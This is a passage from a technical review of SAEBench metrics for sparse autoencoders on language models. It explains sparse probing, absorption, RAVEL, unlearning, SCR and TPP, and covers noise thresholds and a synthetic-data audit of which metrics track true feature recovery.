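**Sparse probing** tests how well a single latent predicts a yes-or-no label, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. Experimenters run labeled texts through the model and the SAE, average each latent's activation over the tokens, and pick the latent whose average differs most between the two groups. They then train a simple classifier to predict the label from that latent alone, using 4,000 texts per task. The score is the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 new texts per task, averaged over the 35 tasks.

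A high score means single latents track the labelled concepts well. Karvonen and colleagues also let the classifier use two or five latents, which shows whether a concept is spread over several. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this test on a dictionary with 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Accuracy rose from 0.72 with one latent to 0.85 with five.

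**Absorption** uses the first letters of words. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on the model's own activations to recognise, for example, tokens that start with S. They treat the classifier's direction $p$ as the model's true direction for "starts with S". Next, they use sparse probing to find the latent that best detects S, and add further latents if these clearly improve detection. These are the main latents for S. If the main latents supply less of the S direction on a token than the model's activation contains, the experimenters measure how much other latents contribute:

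$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and the "other" latents are those that push towards $p$. Suppose the token is "short", the main S latent contributes 2, and a latent for the word "short" contributes 6. The absorption score is then 6/8, or 0.75. It is 0 if the main latents supply the full amount. The dictionary's score is the average over all tokens whose first letter the classifier got right. Lower absorption is better, so SAEBench plots one minus absorption to make higher values better on every metric.

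### Testing whether latents can change a concept

**RAVEL** tests whether editing latents changes one fact about an entity without changing the others. The experimenter encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies some latent values from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. The model then completes sentences about Paris. After a good edit, the completions place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

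Karvonen and colleagues use 7,000 examples to train a binary mask that selects which latents to copy. The data covers cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel Prize winners (country of birth, field and gender). The score is the average of how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same. A supervised method trained for this task reached 0.87, which gives a rough idea of the best achievable score.

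**Unlearning** tests whether a dictionary can remove knowledge of one subject without damaging the rest. The experimenter finds latents that fire often on biology text related to dangerous knowledge but rarely on Wikipedia text, and sets them to a negative value whenever they fire. The model then answers multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and on unrelated subjects such as US history. Karvonen and colleagues try 16 combinations of settings for each dictionary and discard those that push accuracy on the unrelated questions below 99%. Of the rest, they report the one with the lowest accuracy on the biology questions, so a lower score is better.

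RAVEL and unlearning can both succeed when the edited latents hold only part of a concept, because strongly changing a few latents may be enough to alter the model's answers. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced two stricter tests that set latents to zero. Zeroing removes a concept completely only if the chosen latents include every latent that represents it.

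**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training data contains only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as a clue to profession. The experimenter zeroes the latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on data where both professions include men and women. The score is the share of the possible improvement that zeroing achieves:

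$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after zeroing, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 0.60, 0.74 and 0.95, the score is 0.14/0.35, or 0.4.

To rank the latents, the experimenter trains a separate classifier to detect gender. A latent ranks high if its direction aligns with the classifier's and its average activation differs between texts about men and texts about women. The main SAEBench results come from zeroing the top 20 latents, few enough to inspect by hand.

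**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** applies the same idea to several classes, such as five professions, with one classifier for each. The experimenter zeroes the latents for one class and measures how much accuracy every classifier loses:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

$A_j$ is the accuracy of the classifier for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the experimenter zeroes the latents for class $i$. Suppose zeroing the attorney latents lowers the accuracy of the attorney classifier by 25 percentage points and that of the other classifiers by 3 points on average. If the other professions give similar results, the score is 0.22.

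Karvonen and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody knows how many latents SCR and TPP should zero, and that researchers should use the two tests only as additional evidence within a broader suite. Chanin later found both tests unreliable, so any result below that depends on them is weak evidence.

### Which architecture leads depends on the metric

With 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka dictionaries led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. That count overstates their lead because SCR and TPP are unreliable, and because Karvonen and colleagues describe the sparse probing result on the benchmark's website as only near the best. If SCR and TPP are excluded, Matryoshka dictionaries clearly led on two of the remaining six metrics, absorption and RAVEL, and were first or near first on sparse probing.

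The absorption result is the most useful for choosing a dictionary because the gap is so large. It also fits Bussmann and colleagues' finding that, at an L0 of 40, detecting a first letter took an average of one latent in Matryoshka dictionaries and three in BatchTopK dictionaries. If other concepts behave like first letters, a user looking for a general concept is more likely to find it in a single latent with a Matryoshka dictionary than with a BatchTopK one.

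The reconstruction gaps between architectures depend on L0. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of these differences shrank, and only p-annealing and ReLU remained clearly behind. Choosing Matryoshka therefore sacrifices the most reconstruction quality when the code must be very sparse. But above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often has no advantage on the other metrics. Its advantage is also smaller, or absent, in narrower dictionaries.

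The metrics are less useful for choosing among the other newer architectures. Karvonen and colleagues found it hard to tell TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealing apart on most of the suite. Where these do differ, the metrics can disagree about which is better. For example, p-annealing consistently beats Gated on absorption but does worse on loss recovered.

ReLU dictionaries with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best scores on sparse probing with one latent. Someone who selected by this metric alone would choose ReLU, even though it had the worst loss recovered and every other architecture beat it on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

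The absorption result for ReLU dictionaries also depended on how well the researchers had trained them. In the first version of the benchmark, from December 2024, ReLU dictionaries showed less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues then improved the training method, and by March 2025 ReLU dictionaries had the highest absorption of all. The researchers believe the earlier dictionaries did well because many of their latents were dead. This makes sense, since a dead latent can't take over cases from a more general one. A good absorption score could therefore be a sign of poor training, so a user should also check the share of dead latents.

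### Wider dictionaries gain on some metrics and lose on others

As width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, autointerp scores and loss recovered generally rose for every architecture. Anyone choosing by either metric would tend to pick the widest dictionary. But absorption worsened for every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fell for most architectures but generally rose for Matryoshka.

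Karvonen and colleagues saw much the same pattern in Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents, on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Autointerp and loss recovered improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP became worse. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the absorption metric, also found more absorption in wider and sparser Gemma Scope dictionaries.

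Chanin's evaluation of two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B shows roughly how large these differences are. Each score below is an average over five runs. The dictionaries differ in width and may also differ in L0, so width may not fully explain the differences in score.

| Metric (higher is better) | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Autointerp | 0.820 | 0.839 |
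| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, five datasets | 0.756 | 0.722 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| SCR, 20 latents (unreliable) | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| TPP, 20 latents (unreliable) | 0.069 | 0.045 |

The wider dictionary is slightly better on autointerp and RAVEL. It is worse on the standard sparse probing test, but the difference disappears in a later version of the test with many more datasets. It also scores much lower on SCR, which would be the best reason to prefer the narrower dictionary if SCR were trustworthy.

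Karvonen and colleagues suggest that width hurts these metrics because of feature splitting. When a general concept is split among narrower latents, no single latent covers it, so zeroing a few of them leaves much of the concept in place. Matryoshka training protects the general latents, which would explain why it holds up better as width increases.

They also considered a simpler explanation for the lower SCR scores of wider dictionaries, that 20 latents are a smaller share of a wide dictionary than of a narrow one. To check this, they varied the number of zeroed latents from 5 to 500, and most architectures still did worse at the larger width. ReLU was an exception, but its scores were very low to begin with.

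Training may also be a factor. Every dictionary was trained on the same amount of data, but one with 65,000 latents has many more parameters than one with 4,000 and may need more data. Karvonen and colleagues say longer training could be worthwhile for wide dictionaries.

Longer training can help some metrics and hurt others. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEBench scores for BatchTopK dictionaries with about 64,000 latents, trained on the language model Qwen3-8B. With a hundred times as much training data and nearly the same L0, autointerp rose from 0.852 to 0.866 and loss recovered rose from 0.984 to 0.989. But absorption, where lower is better, rose from 0.026 to 0.120, and sparse probing with one latent fell from 0.703 to 0.669. This compares only two dictionaries, but the SAEBench website also notes that absorption increases with training time. More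 training data is therefore unlikely to remove the conflict between readability and absorption.

### Which L0 to choose

No value of L0 is best on every metric. A low L0 often gives higher autointerp scores, while a high L0 gives better reconstruction, less absorption and higher scores on RAVEL and TPP. Sparse probing and SCR scores tend to be best in between.

Karvonen and colleagues were surprised that RAVEL and TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400, far outside the usual range. They suggest that a very sparse code has to combine several concepts in each latent. For example, one latent for "red triangle" is sparser than separate latents for "red" and "triangle", but zeroing or copying it changes colour and shape together. This should affect SCR too, but its scores are best at a moderate L0. Karvonen and colleagues had already found in the 2024 experiments that the best sparsity differed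 considerably between SCR and TPP. The disagreement may be due more to these two metrics than to L0, but even without them, RAVEL and absorption scores are better at a higher L0.

To compare training methods, Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several dictionaries with each method, at L0 values from 20 to 200, along with directly comparable baselines. The range comes from earlier work that found the most readable latents there. They recommend several L0 values because many scores depend strongly on L0. A dictionary with an L0 of 120 may do better on RAVEL than one with an L0 of 40 only because it is less sparse. If its method also does better when the dictionaries are compared at equal L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, the method is a more likely explanation. The same check is useful when choosing among dictionaries that other people have trained.

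SAEBench suggests an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable compromise for someone who wants one dictionary for several purposes. This range is based on how each metric changed with L0, and it partly reflects SCR and TPP. But someone with a single purpose can do better by following the metric closest to it. A user who mainly wants to interpret latents could go lower, and one who wants to edit facts could go higher.

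Some evidence also favors avoiding the lowest L0 values. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data in which 11 features were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some features together but still learned many correct latents. With an L0 of 5, it blended features that tend to occur together, and every latent was affected. Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so users can't pick a value from this result. But it suggests that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high, which is a concern when choosing by autointerp because that tends to push L0 down.

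### Why the benchmark has no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight metrics because users have different priorities and the metrics differ in scale and noise. Scale matters in the comparison at an L0 of 40. On one minus absorption, Matryoshka scores 0.95 and BatchTopK 0.51, a difference of 0.44. On explained variance, BatchTopK leads by 0.72 to 0.70, a difference of 0.02. A simple average of the two metrics would favour Matryoshka by a wide margin, and explained variance would need 22 times the weight of absorption to produce a tie. Counting how many of the two metrics each architecture wins would also produce a tie.

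Neither method accounts for how much a loss of 0.02 in explained variance matters to the user. It may not matter at all to someone who only wants to find general concepts, but it could matter a lot to someone who runs the model on the reconstructed activations. The refusal is therefore reasonable for a public benchmark. Each user must still decide how to weigh the metrics, and some ways of doing this require fewer arbitrary choices than a weighted average.

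### How far the results apply

The biggest limitation that Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge is the small number of labelled concepts. Absorption covers only first letters, and RAVEL covers six attributes of two kinds of entity. SCR uses eight pairs of classes, and TPP uses ten classes. The SCR and TPP classes all come from the same two datasets, one of biographies and one of Amazon reviews, which also supply some of the sparse probing tasks. A dictionary that represents professions well could therefore score higher on SCR, TPP and sparse probing at once, so a lead on five of eight metrics is not the same as five independent results.

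Sparse probing scores also fall within a narrow range, so they give little help in choosing among SAEs. All the dictionaries clearly beat a classifier that sees only one entry of the model's activation vector (0.65 on Gemma 2 2B), which shows that SAEs isolate these concepts better than single neurons do. Gao and colleagues had earlier called their own probing metric "quite noisy", even though it used 61 datasets.

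The unlearning test is limited in a different way because it needs a model that already answers the questions well, and Gemma 2 2B did so on only one of the available test sets. For both Gemma models, dictionaries trained on the last layer tested scored close to zero at every width, so comparing scores there would be almost no help in judging which dictionary is better.

Results on other metrics also depend on the layer. In the December 2024 tests on Gemma 2 2B, wider dictionaries were always worse on sparse probing at layer 5, but the results were mixed at layer 19. Someone working on an early layer can't assume that the published findings for layer 12 apply.

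On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the trends in reconstruction were the same as on Gemma 2 2B, but those in sparse probing, absorption, SCR and TPP were substantially different. For example, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents spelling, professions and demographics too weakly for these tests to work. If they are right, the Gemma results are the better guide for modern models, which are far larger than either of these two.

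The width results, which were similar on Gemma 2 9B, give some support for this. But the Gemma Scope dictionaries used for that model all have the JumpReLU architecture, so they can't show whether Matryoshka keeps its lead on a larger model. Anyone choosing an architecture for such a model would need to run the comparison again.

Some metrics are hard to apply to other models. Chanin points out that the prompts and entities in SAEBench's RAVEL test were chosen specifically for Gemma 2 2B. The unlearning test depends on what the model knows. Without these two and the unreliable SCR and TPP, four metrics remain: loss recovered, autointerp, sparse probing and absorption. Running all four on a dictionary with 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B took 47 minutes, about five times as long as autointerp alone. Most of the extra time goes to absorption, which is also the metric on which architectures differed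 most.

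## How large a difference between two scores must be before it counts

Suppose one dictionary has an autointerp score of 0.839 and another has 0.850. The 0.011 gap is a reason to prefer the second only if it is larger than the difference between two evaluations of the same dictionary with different random seeds. Most metrics involve random choices, such as which latents to sample or which texts to train a classifier on, so the score varies slightly with the seed. Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to be deterministic, which makes its results reproducible, but a single run doesn't show this variation.

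Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, measured the variation in an audit of six metrics: autointerp, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, sparse probing and sae-probes. Chanin also tracked the scores during training and compared some of them with the true features of artificial data.

The sae-probes metric is a newer version of sparse probing with 113 classification tasks instead of 35. The tasks come from *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a software package that grew out of a study of SAE probing by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes one task, which is to identify whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. The classifiers also differ from those in the older test. Their training penalises large weights, and the software picks the penalty's strength by trying several values on held-out data.

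### Scoring the same dictionary five times

Chanin ran each metric with five random seeds on the Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary stayed the same, so any spread in the scores is noise in the metric. The last column below shows how far apart two dictionaries' scores must be, with one run each, for noise to be an unlikely explanation.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
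|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
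| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The minimum reliable difference follows from the standard deviation. If one evaluation has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two independent evaluations has a variance of $2\sigma^2$ and so a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If we knew $\sigma$ exactly, 95% of the differences between two equally good dictionaries would be smaller than $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\,\sigma$. But five runs give only a rough estimate $s$, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. Chanin therefore replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

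$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

For autointerp, $s$ is 0.004, so the threshold is 0.016. The two scores, 0.839 and 0.850, differ by 0.011, which is too little to tell the dictionaries apart. The second dictionary may still be better, but one run of each isn't enough to show this.

More runs can help. If a user evaluates each dictionary $R$ times and compares the averages, the threshold becomes

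$$|\Delta|^{*}_{R} = t_{0.025,\,2R-2} \cdot s\,\sqrt{2/R}$$

The threshold is about $2.3\,s$ for three runs and $1.5\,s$ for five. (Chanin gives $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, but these don't match the formula.) For autointerp, the thresholds are about 0.009 and 0.006. If 0.839 and 0.850 were averages over three runs each, the difference of 0.011 would count. Since an autointerp run takes only minutes, repeating runs is a quick way to settle a close comparison.

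In Chanin's five-run averages, most of the gaps between the 16,000-latent and 65,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionaries are larger than the noise, including the wider dictionary's higher scores on autointerp and RAVEL and its lower score on sparse probing with one latent. But the TPP gap of 0.024 at 20 latents is within the noise, since the threshold for these two dictionaries is about 0.027 even with five runs each. With a single run each, the sparse probing gap of 0.034 would also have been just below its threshold.

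The thresholds are not accurate to three decimal places. Chanin repeated the test on the narrower Gemma Scope dictionary and on dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. For sparse probing with one latent, the standard deviation ranged from 0.003 to 0.009, so the threshold ranged from 0.012 to 0.035. Chanin recommends recalculating the threshold for the dictionary being evaluated when a comparison is close.

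The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If a user tests both dictionaries on the same texts, the scores may share some error that cancels out in the difference, and the threshold is then too strict. The threshold is too lenient for ranking many dictionaries, because it applies to a single comparison. Ranking 126 candidates involves 7,875 pairs, and about 390 of them would pass a 5% test by chance even if all the candidates were equally good.

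### Where the noise comes from

Part of the noise in autointerp scores comes from which 1,000 latents are sampled. When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents in every run, the standard deviation for the 65,000-latent dictionary fell from 0.004 to 0.002, and the remaining noise came from the language models that write and test the explanations. For the 16,000-latent dictionary, fixing the sample made no clear difference. This fix doesn't work for comparing two dictionaries, because latent 500 in one has no connection to latent 500 in the other. The practical alternative is to sample more latents from each.

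RAVEL's score is stable across runs because variations in its two parts nearly cancel. The parts, which measure changing the intended attribute and leaving the others alone, have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average has one of only 0.001. A run that scores higher on one part must therefore usually score lower on the other by nearly the same amount. A single run is enough to compare averages safely, but not to compare either part alone. Someone who cares mainly about changing the intended attribute needs a gap of about 0.075 between two scores on that part.

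For probing, using more tasks appears to reduce noise. With one latent, the standard deviation on the wider Gemma Scope dictionary was 0.009 for sparse probing and 0.001 for sae-probes. If each task's error were independent, going from 35 tasks to 113 would cut the noise only by a factor of about 1.8, so more careful classifier training probably contributes too. On the Llama dictionary, however, both versions had a standard deviation of 0.003.

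### Noise from training

Repeated evaluation can show that one dictionary scores higher than another, which is enough for choosing between two finished dictionaries but not for choosing the settings for a new one. Training also starts from random values, so the same settings give a different dictionary with each seed.

Chanin studied this with two sets of dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, all with about 33,000 latents. The mixed set has four dictionaries that differ a lot: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka with an average of 50 active latents, and one of each with an average of 100. Chanin trained them on 1.5 billion tokens and saved 28 checkpoints of each. The Matryoshka set has four variants that differ only in how many nested sizes, from one to four, the trainer draws at random at each step. Chanin trained each variant from three random seeds, on 300 million tokens per seed, which gave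 12 dictionaries.

On the mixed set, Chanin divided the spread between the four dictionaries' average scores by the typical jitter from one checkpoint to the next. This signal-to-noise ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for sparse probing with one latent, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for autointerp. Chanin says that when the ratio is 2 or less, picking a winner from a single checkpoint is roughly a coin flip. This seems too harsh for autointerp. If the quality differences and the jitter are both normally distributed, scores from one checkpoint would rank two dictionaries correctly about 84% of the time at a ratio of 1.8. The remaining 16% is still a high error rate for a test meant to tell BatchTopK from Matryoshka.

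For the Matryoshka set, Chanin split the variance of each metric into three parts. $V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the average scores of the four variants, which is the signal. $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between training seeds within a variant, and $V_{\text{snap}}$ is the variance between checkpoints within a training run. The share that reflects the choice of variant is then

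$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snap}}}$$

Pure noise also produces a share above zero, so Chanin simulated 5,000 sets of random scores. Fewer than one in a thousand had a share above 0.20, which Chanin treats as the cut-off for a clear signal.

| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
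| sae-probes, one latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Only 7 of 34 metrics passed the cut-off: three measures of reconstruction, the share of live latents, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. The 34 include every setting of every test, and 14 of them are versions of SCR and TPP. Without those 14, 7 of 20 passed, but several of the seven are also near-duplicates, such as mean squared error and explained variance.

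Sparse probing with one latent shows why a small evaluation error isn't enough to trust a difference between scores. Training seeds account for 71% of the variance in its scores in this set, and the choice of variant accounts for 5%. A researcher who trained each variant once would mostly be comparing seeds. A different variant scored highest for each of the three seeds, and the same happened with eight other metrics, including SCR at 10 latents. Chanin notes that this count is not evidence on its own, because if winners were picked at random, all three seeds would have different winners 38% of the time.

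The cut-off of 0.20 makes the division look sharper than it is. Checkpoint variance includes steady improvement from training, so the share is too low for a metric that keeps improving. Explained variance has a share of only 0.39, yet it ranked the four variants in the same order for every seed. Autointerp missed the cut-off, but its rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.67, the same as for sae-probes with one latent. The average correlation was only 0.20 for RAVEL, which passed the cut-off.

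This matters more to researchers who improve SAEs through many small changes than to users choosing among existing dictionaries. The researchers need to detect the effect of each change, and most of the suite's metrics can't do that without several training runs. For a user, if two candidates are so similar that repeated evaluations can't separate them, picking the wrong one is unlikely to make much difference to the quality being measured.

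### Why some disagreement between metrics is noise

Chanin also used rank correlation to measure how well the metrics agree on which dictionary is best. It is 1 if two metrics put the dictionaries in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Chanin left out metrics with more jitter than signal. The average correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 on the mixed set. On the Matryoshka set it was 0.08, so one metric's ranking gave almost no information about another's. The correlation between sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten was even negative, at −0.4.

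Two metrics can have a low correlation because they measure different qualities or because their scores are noisy. If both measure the same quality, but it accounts for only 25% of the variance in each score and independent noise accounts for the rest, their scores will have a correlation of 0.25. When dictionaries are very different, quality accounts for more of the variance and the correlation rises, which matches the higher agreement on the mixed set.

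The same problem arises with only two dictionaries. Suppose the first scores 0.850 on autointerp and 0.722 on sparse probing with one latent, while the second scores 0.839 and 0.740. The gaps are 0.011 and 0.018, both below their respective thresholds of 0.016 and 0.035, so the user doesn't yet have to choose between readable latents and accurate detection.

Other disagreements between metrics persist when training is repeated with different seeds. In the Matryoshka set, all three seeds gave the best reconstruction with one nested size, but the best five-latent sae-probes score with two nested sizes. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives a larger example from artificial data, with five seeds for each of several architectures. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before selecting the next, had the best reconstruction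 but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. The variation between seeds was mostly too small to see on the plots.

*SAE Bench*, the documentation for the benchmark's software, notes that comparing methods at several L0 values also helps to rule out noise. If two methods were equally good and the errors independent, the chance that one or the other would win at all six of SAEBench's target values would be 1 in 32. So a small lead at every L0 can be stronger evidence than a larger lead at one. Each L0 value also requires a separate training run, so this check covers some of the training noise that repeated evaluation misses.

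### Checking the scores against known features

A metric can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. For example, the number of latents in a dictionary has no noise, but it does not measure quality. Testing whether a score tracks quality requires data whose true features are known.

SynthSAEBench provides such data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created 16,384 feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions. The generator decides at random which features are active, gives each one a strength, and adds them up:

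$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\, d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero when inactive), and $b$ is a constant. An SAE trains on the vectors $a$ without being given the directions.

The generator imitates several properties that researchers expect in language models. Some features are common but most are rare, about 34 are active at a time, and they are in superposition. About two thirds belong to trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of a parent can be active at a time. For example, "dog" and "bird" could be children of "animal". The standard dictionary has only 4,096 latents because real dictionaries are probably also too narrow to hold every feature of a language model.

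Two scores measure how well an SAE has recovered the features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the directions match as closely as possible, then averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. If three latents have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with their features, the MCC is 0.7.

The F1 score measures whether latents fire at the right times. It combines precision, the share of a latent's firings on which its feature is really present, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires:

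$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a feature occurs 100 times and its latent fires on 60 of those times and on 20 other inputs, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6, and F1 is about 0.67. The best dictionaries reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Supervised classifiers trained on the same activations reached 0.974, so the activations contained the information, but the SAEs did not fully separate it.

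For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five architectures at seven sparsity levels. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the 4,096 most frequent true features, with the right activations. Chanin then recreated sparse probing, SCR and TPP with artificial features as the concepts. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. If a metric works, SAEs with a higher MCC or F1 should also score higher on it.

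Sparse probing passed. On tasks about features that the dictionaries had room for, its rank correlation with MCC was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. Its correlation with F1 was weaker, and in one case slightly negative, but Chanin accepts agreement with either score because the two measure different aspects of quality. On control tasks about features too rare for the dictionaries to represent, most of the correlations with MCC were near zero or negative.

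But sparse probing was poor at distinguishing between good dictionaries. With 16 latents and single-feature tasks, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A user who sees two accuracies near 1 should therefore try harder tasks or fewer latents before treating the dictionaries as equally good.

### The case against SCR and TPP

Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP. The evidence against TPP is stronger. At 20 latents, the wider Gemma Scope dictionary scored 0.045 on TPP, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Two single runs would have to differ by about 0.063 for the difference to count, which is more than the score itself.

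Repeated runs would reduce the noise, but TPP also has a validity problem. With 10 latents zeroed, which Chanin treats as the usual setting, TPP's correlation was −0.03 with MCC and −0.69 with F1. Zeroing more latents raised the correlation with MCC to 0.46 at 100 latents and 0.60 at 500. But on the mixed set, TPP scores at 50 latents or more fell during training for all four dictionaries, so no setting passed both the correlation test and the training test.

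Some evidence supports TPP. In three variations of the artificial data, its correlation with MCC at 10 latents was between 0.65 and 0.77. But each test had only nine dictionaries, including three deliberately broken ones and the perfect one, and it is much easier to separate broken dictionaries from working ones than to rank the working ones.

SCR's correlation with MCC depends heavily on how many latents the experimenter zeroes. At 10 latents it was 0.65, similar to that of sparse probing. At 50 it was −0.31 and at 500 it was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score lower. Even at 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary, so a user who picked the highest SCR score could pass over a dictionary with no errors.

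SCR also fell during training. For the BatchTopK dictionary with 50 active latents, the score at 10 latents dropped by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens that Chanin analysed. That is three times the minimum reliable difference. Chanin considers such a decline a clear sign of a bad metric, because training should improve an SAE.

This argument isn't conclusive, because training can make some properties worse. Feature absorption tends to increase with training time, and a concept that has spread to other latents is harder to remove by zeroing ten of them. SCR could therefore be measuring a real loss. The results at 10 latents fit this explanation. The score fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries but rose slightly for the Matryoshka dictionary with 50 active latents, and Matryoshka training limits absorption. However, absorption doesn't explain the perfect dictionary's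 low score, which is the more serious problem.

Chanin's last argument is that SCR's correlation with MCC changes when the artificial data changes. Among trained SAEs, it was 0.90 when the strengths of features varied more and −0.10 when features were active more often. Each figure comes from five SAEs, and a rank correlation among five items can vary widely by chance, so these results add little to the case.

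TPP shouldn't influence the choice of a dictionary. SCR at 10 or 20 latents may contain some information, but users can't tell when it is misleading. The software documentation still lists both tests, so anyone who runs the full suite will get these scores and has to leave them out. On Gemma 2 2B, RAVEL is a better test of whether latents can change one concept without affecting others, because it is far less noisy and its scores improve with training.

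### What the audit could not test

Neither autointerp nor RAVEL has passed a test against known features, because artificial features have no text for a judge to read and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers can change. Autointerp is repeatable and improves with training, but the audit can't show that a higher score means a dictionary is closer to the model's true features. Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp also don't use the decoder, so shuffling its directions left their scores unchanged.

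Chanin did not audit absorption, reasoning that it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't a general measure of quality. So there is no minimum reliable difference for absorption, the metric on which architectures differ most. Noise probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between BatchTopK and Matryoshka at an L0 of 40. To judge a gap of a few hundredths, a user would have to run the test several times and apply the formula above. Chanin also did not audit unlearning, because it needs a model trained to follow instructions.

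The evidence on training noise comes from one layer of one language model. Chanin trained each dictionary in the mixed set only once. The Matryoshka set has three seeds per variant, the minimum for splitting the variance. The 300 million tokens used there may also have been too few for training to converge, since SAEBench's own dictionaries were trained on 500 million.

A more basic limit of the artificial data is that every feature in it is a straight direction, which may not be true of all concepts in a language model. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap, either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the data as a minimum test for SAE architectures, because an architecture that fails under such favourable conditions has little hope of working on real models. The same reasoning applies to metrics. SCR fails to identify a perfect dictionary, which is a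 strong reason to distrust it. Sparse probing succeeds, but this is weaker evidence that it ranks dictionaries correctly on a real model.

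## Whether dictionaries with random parts score as well as trained ones

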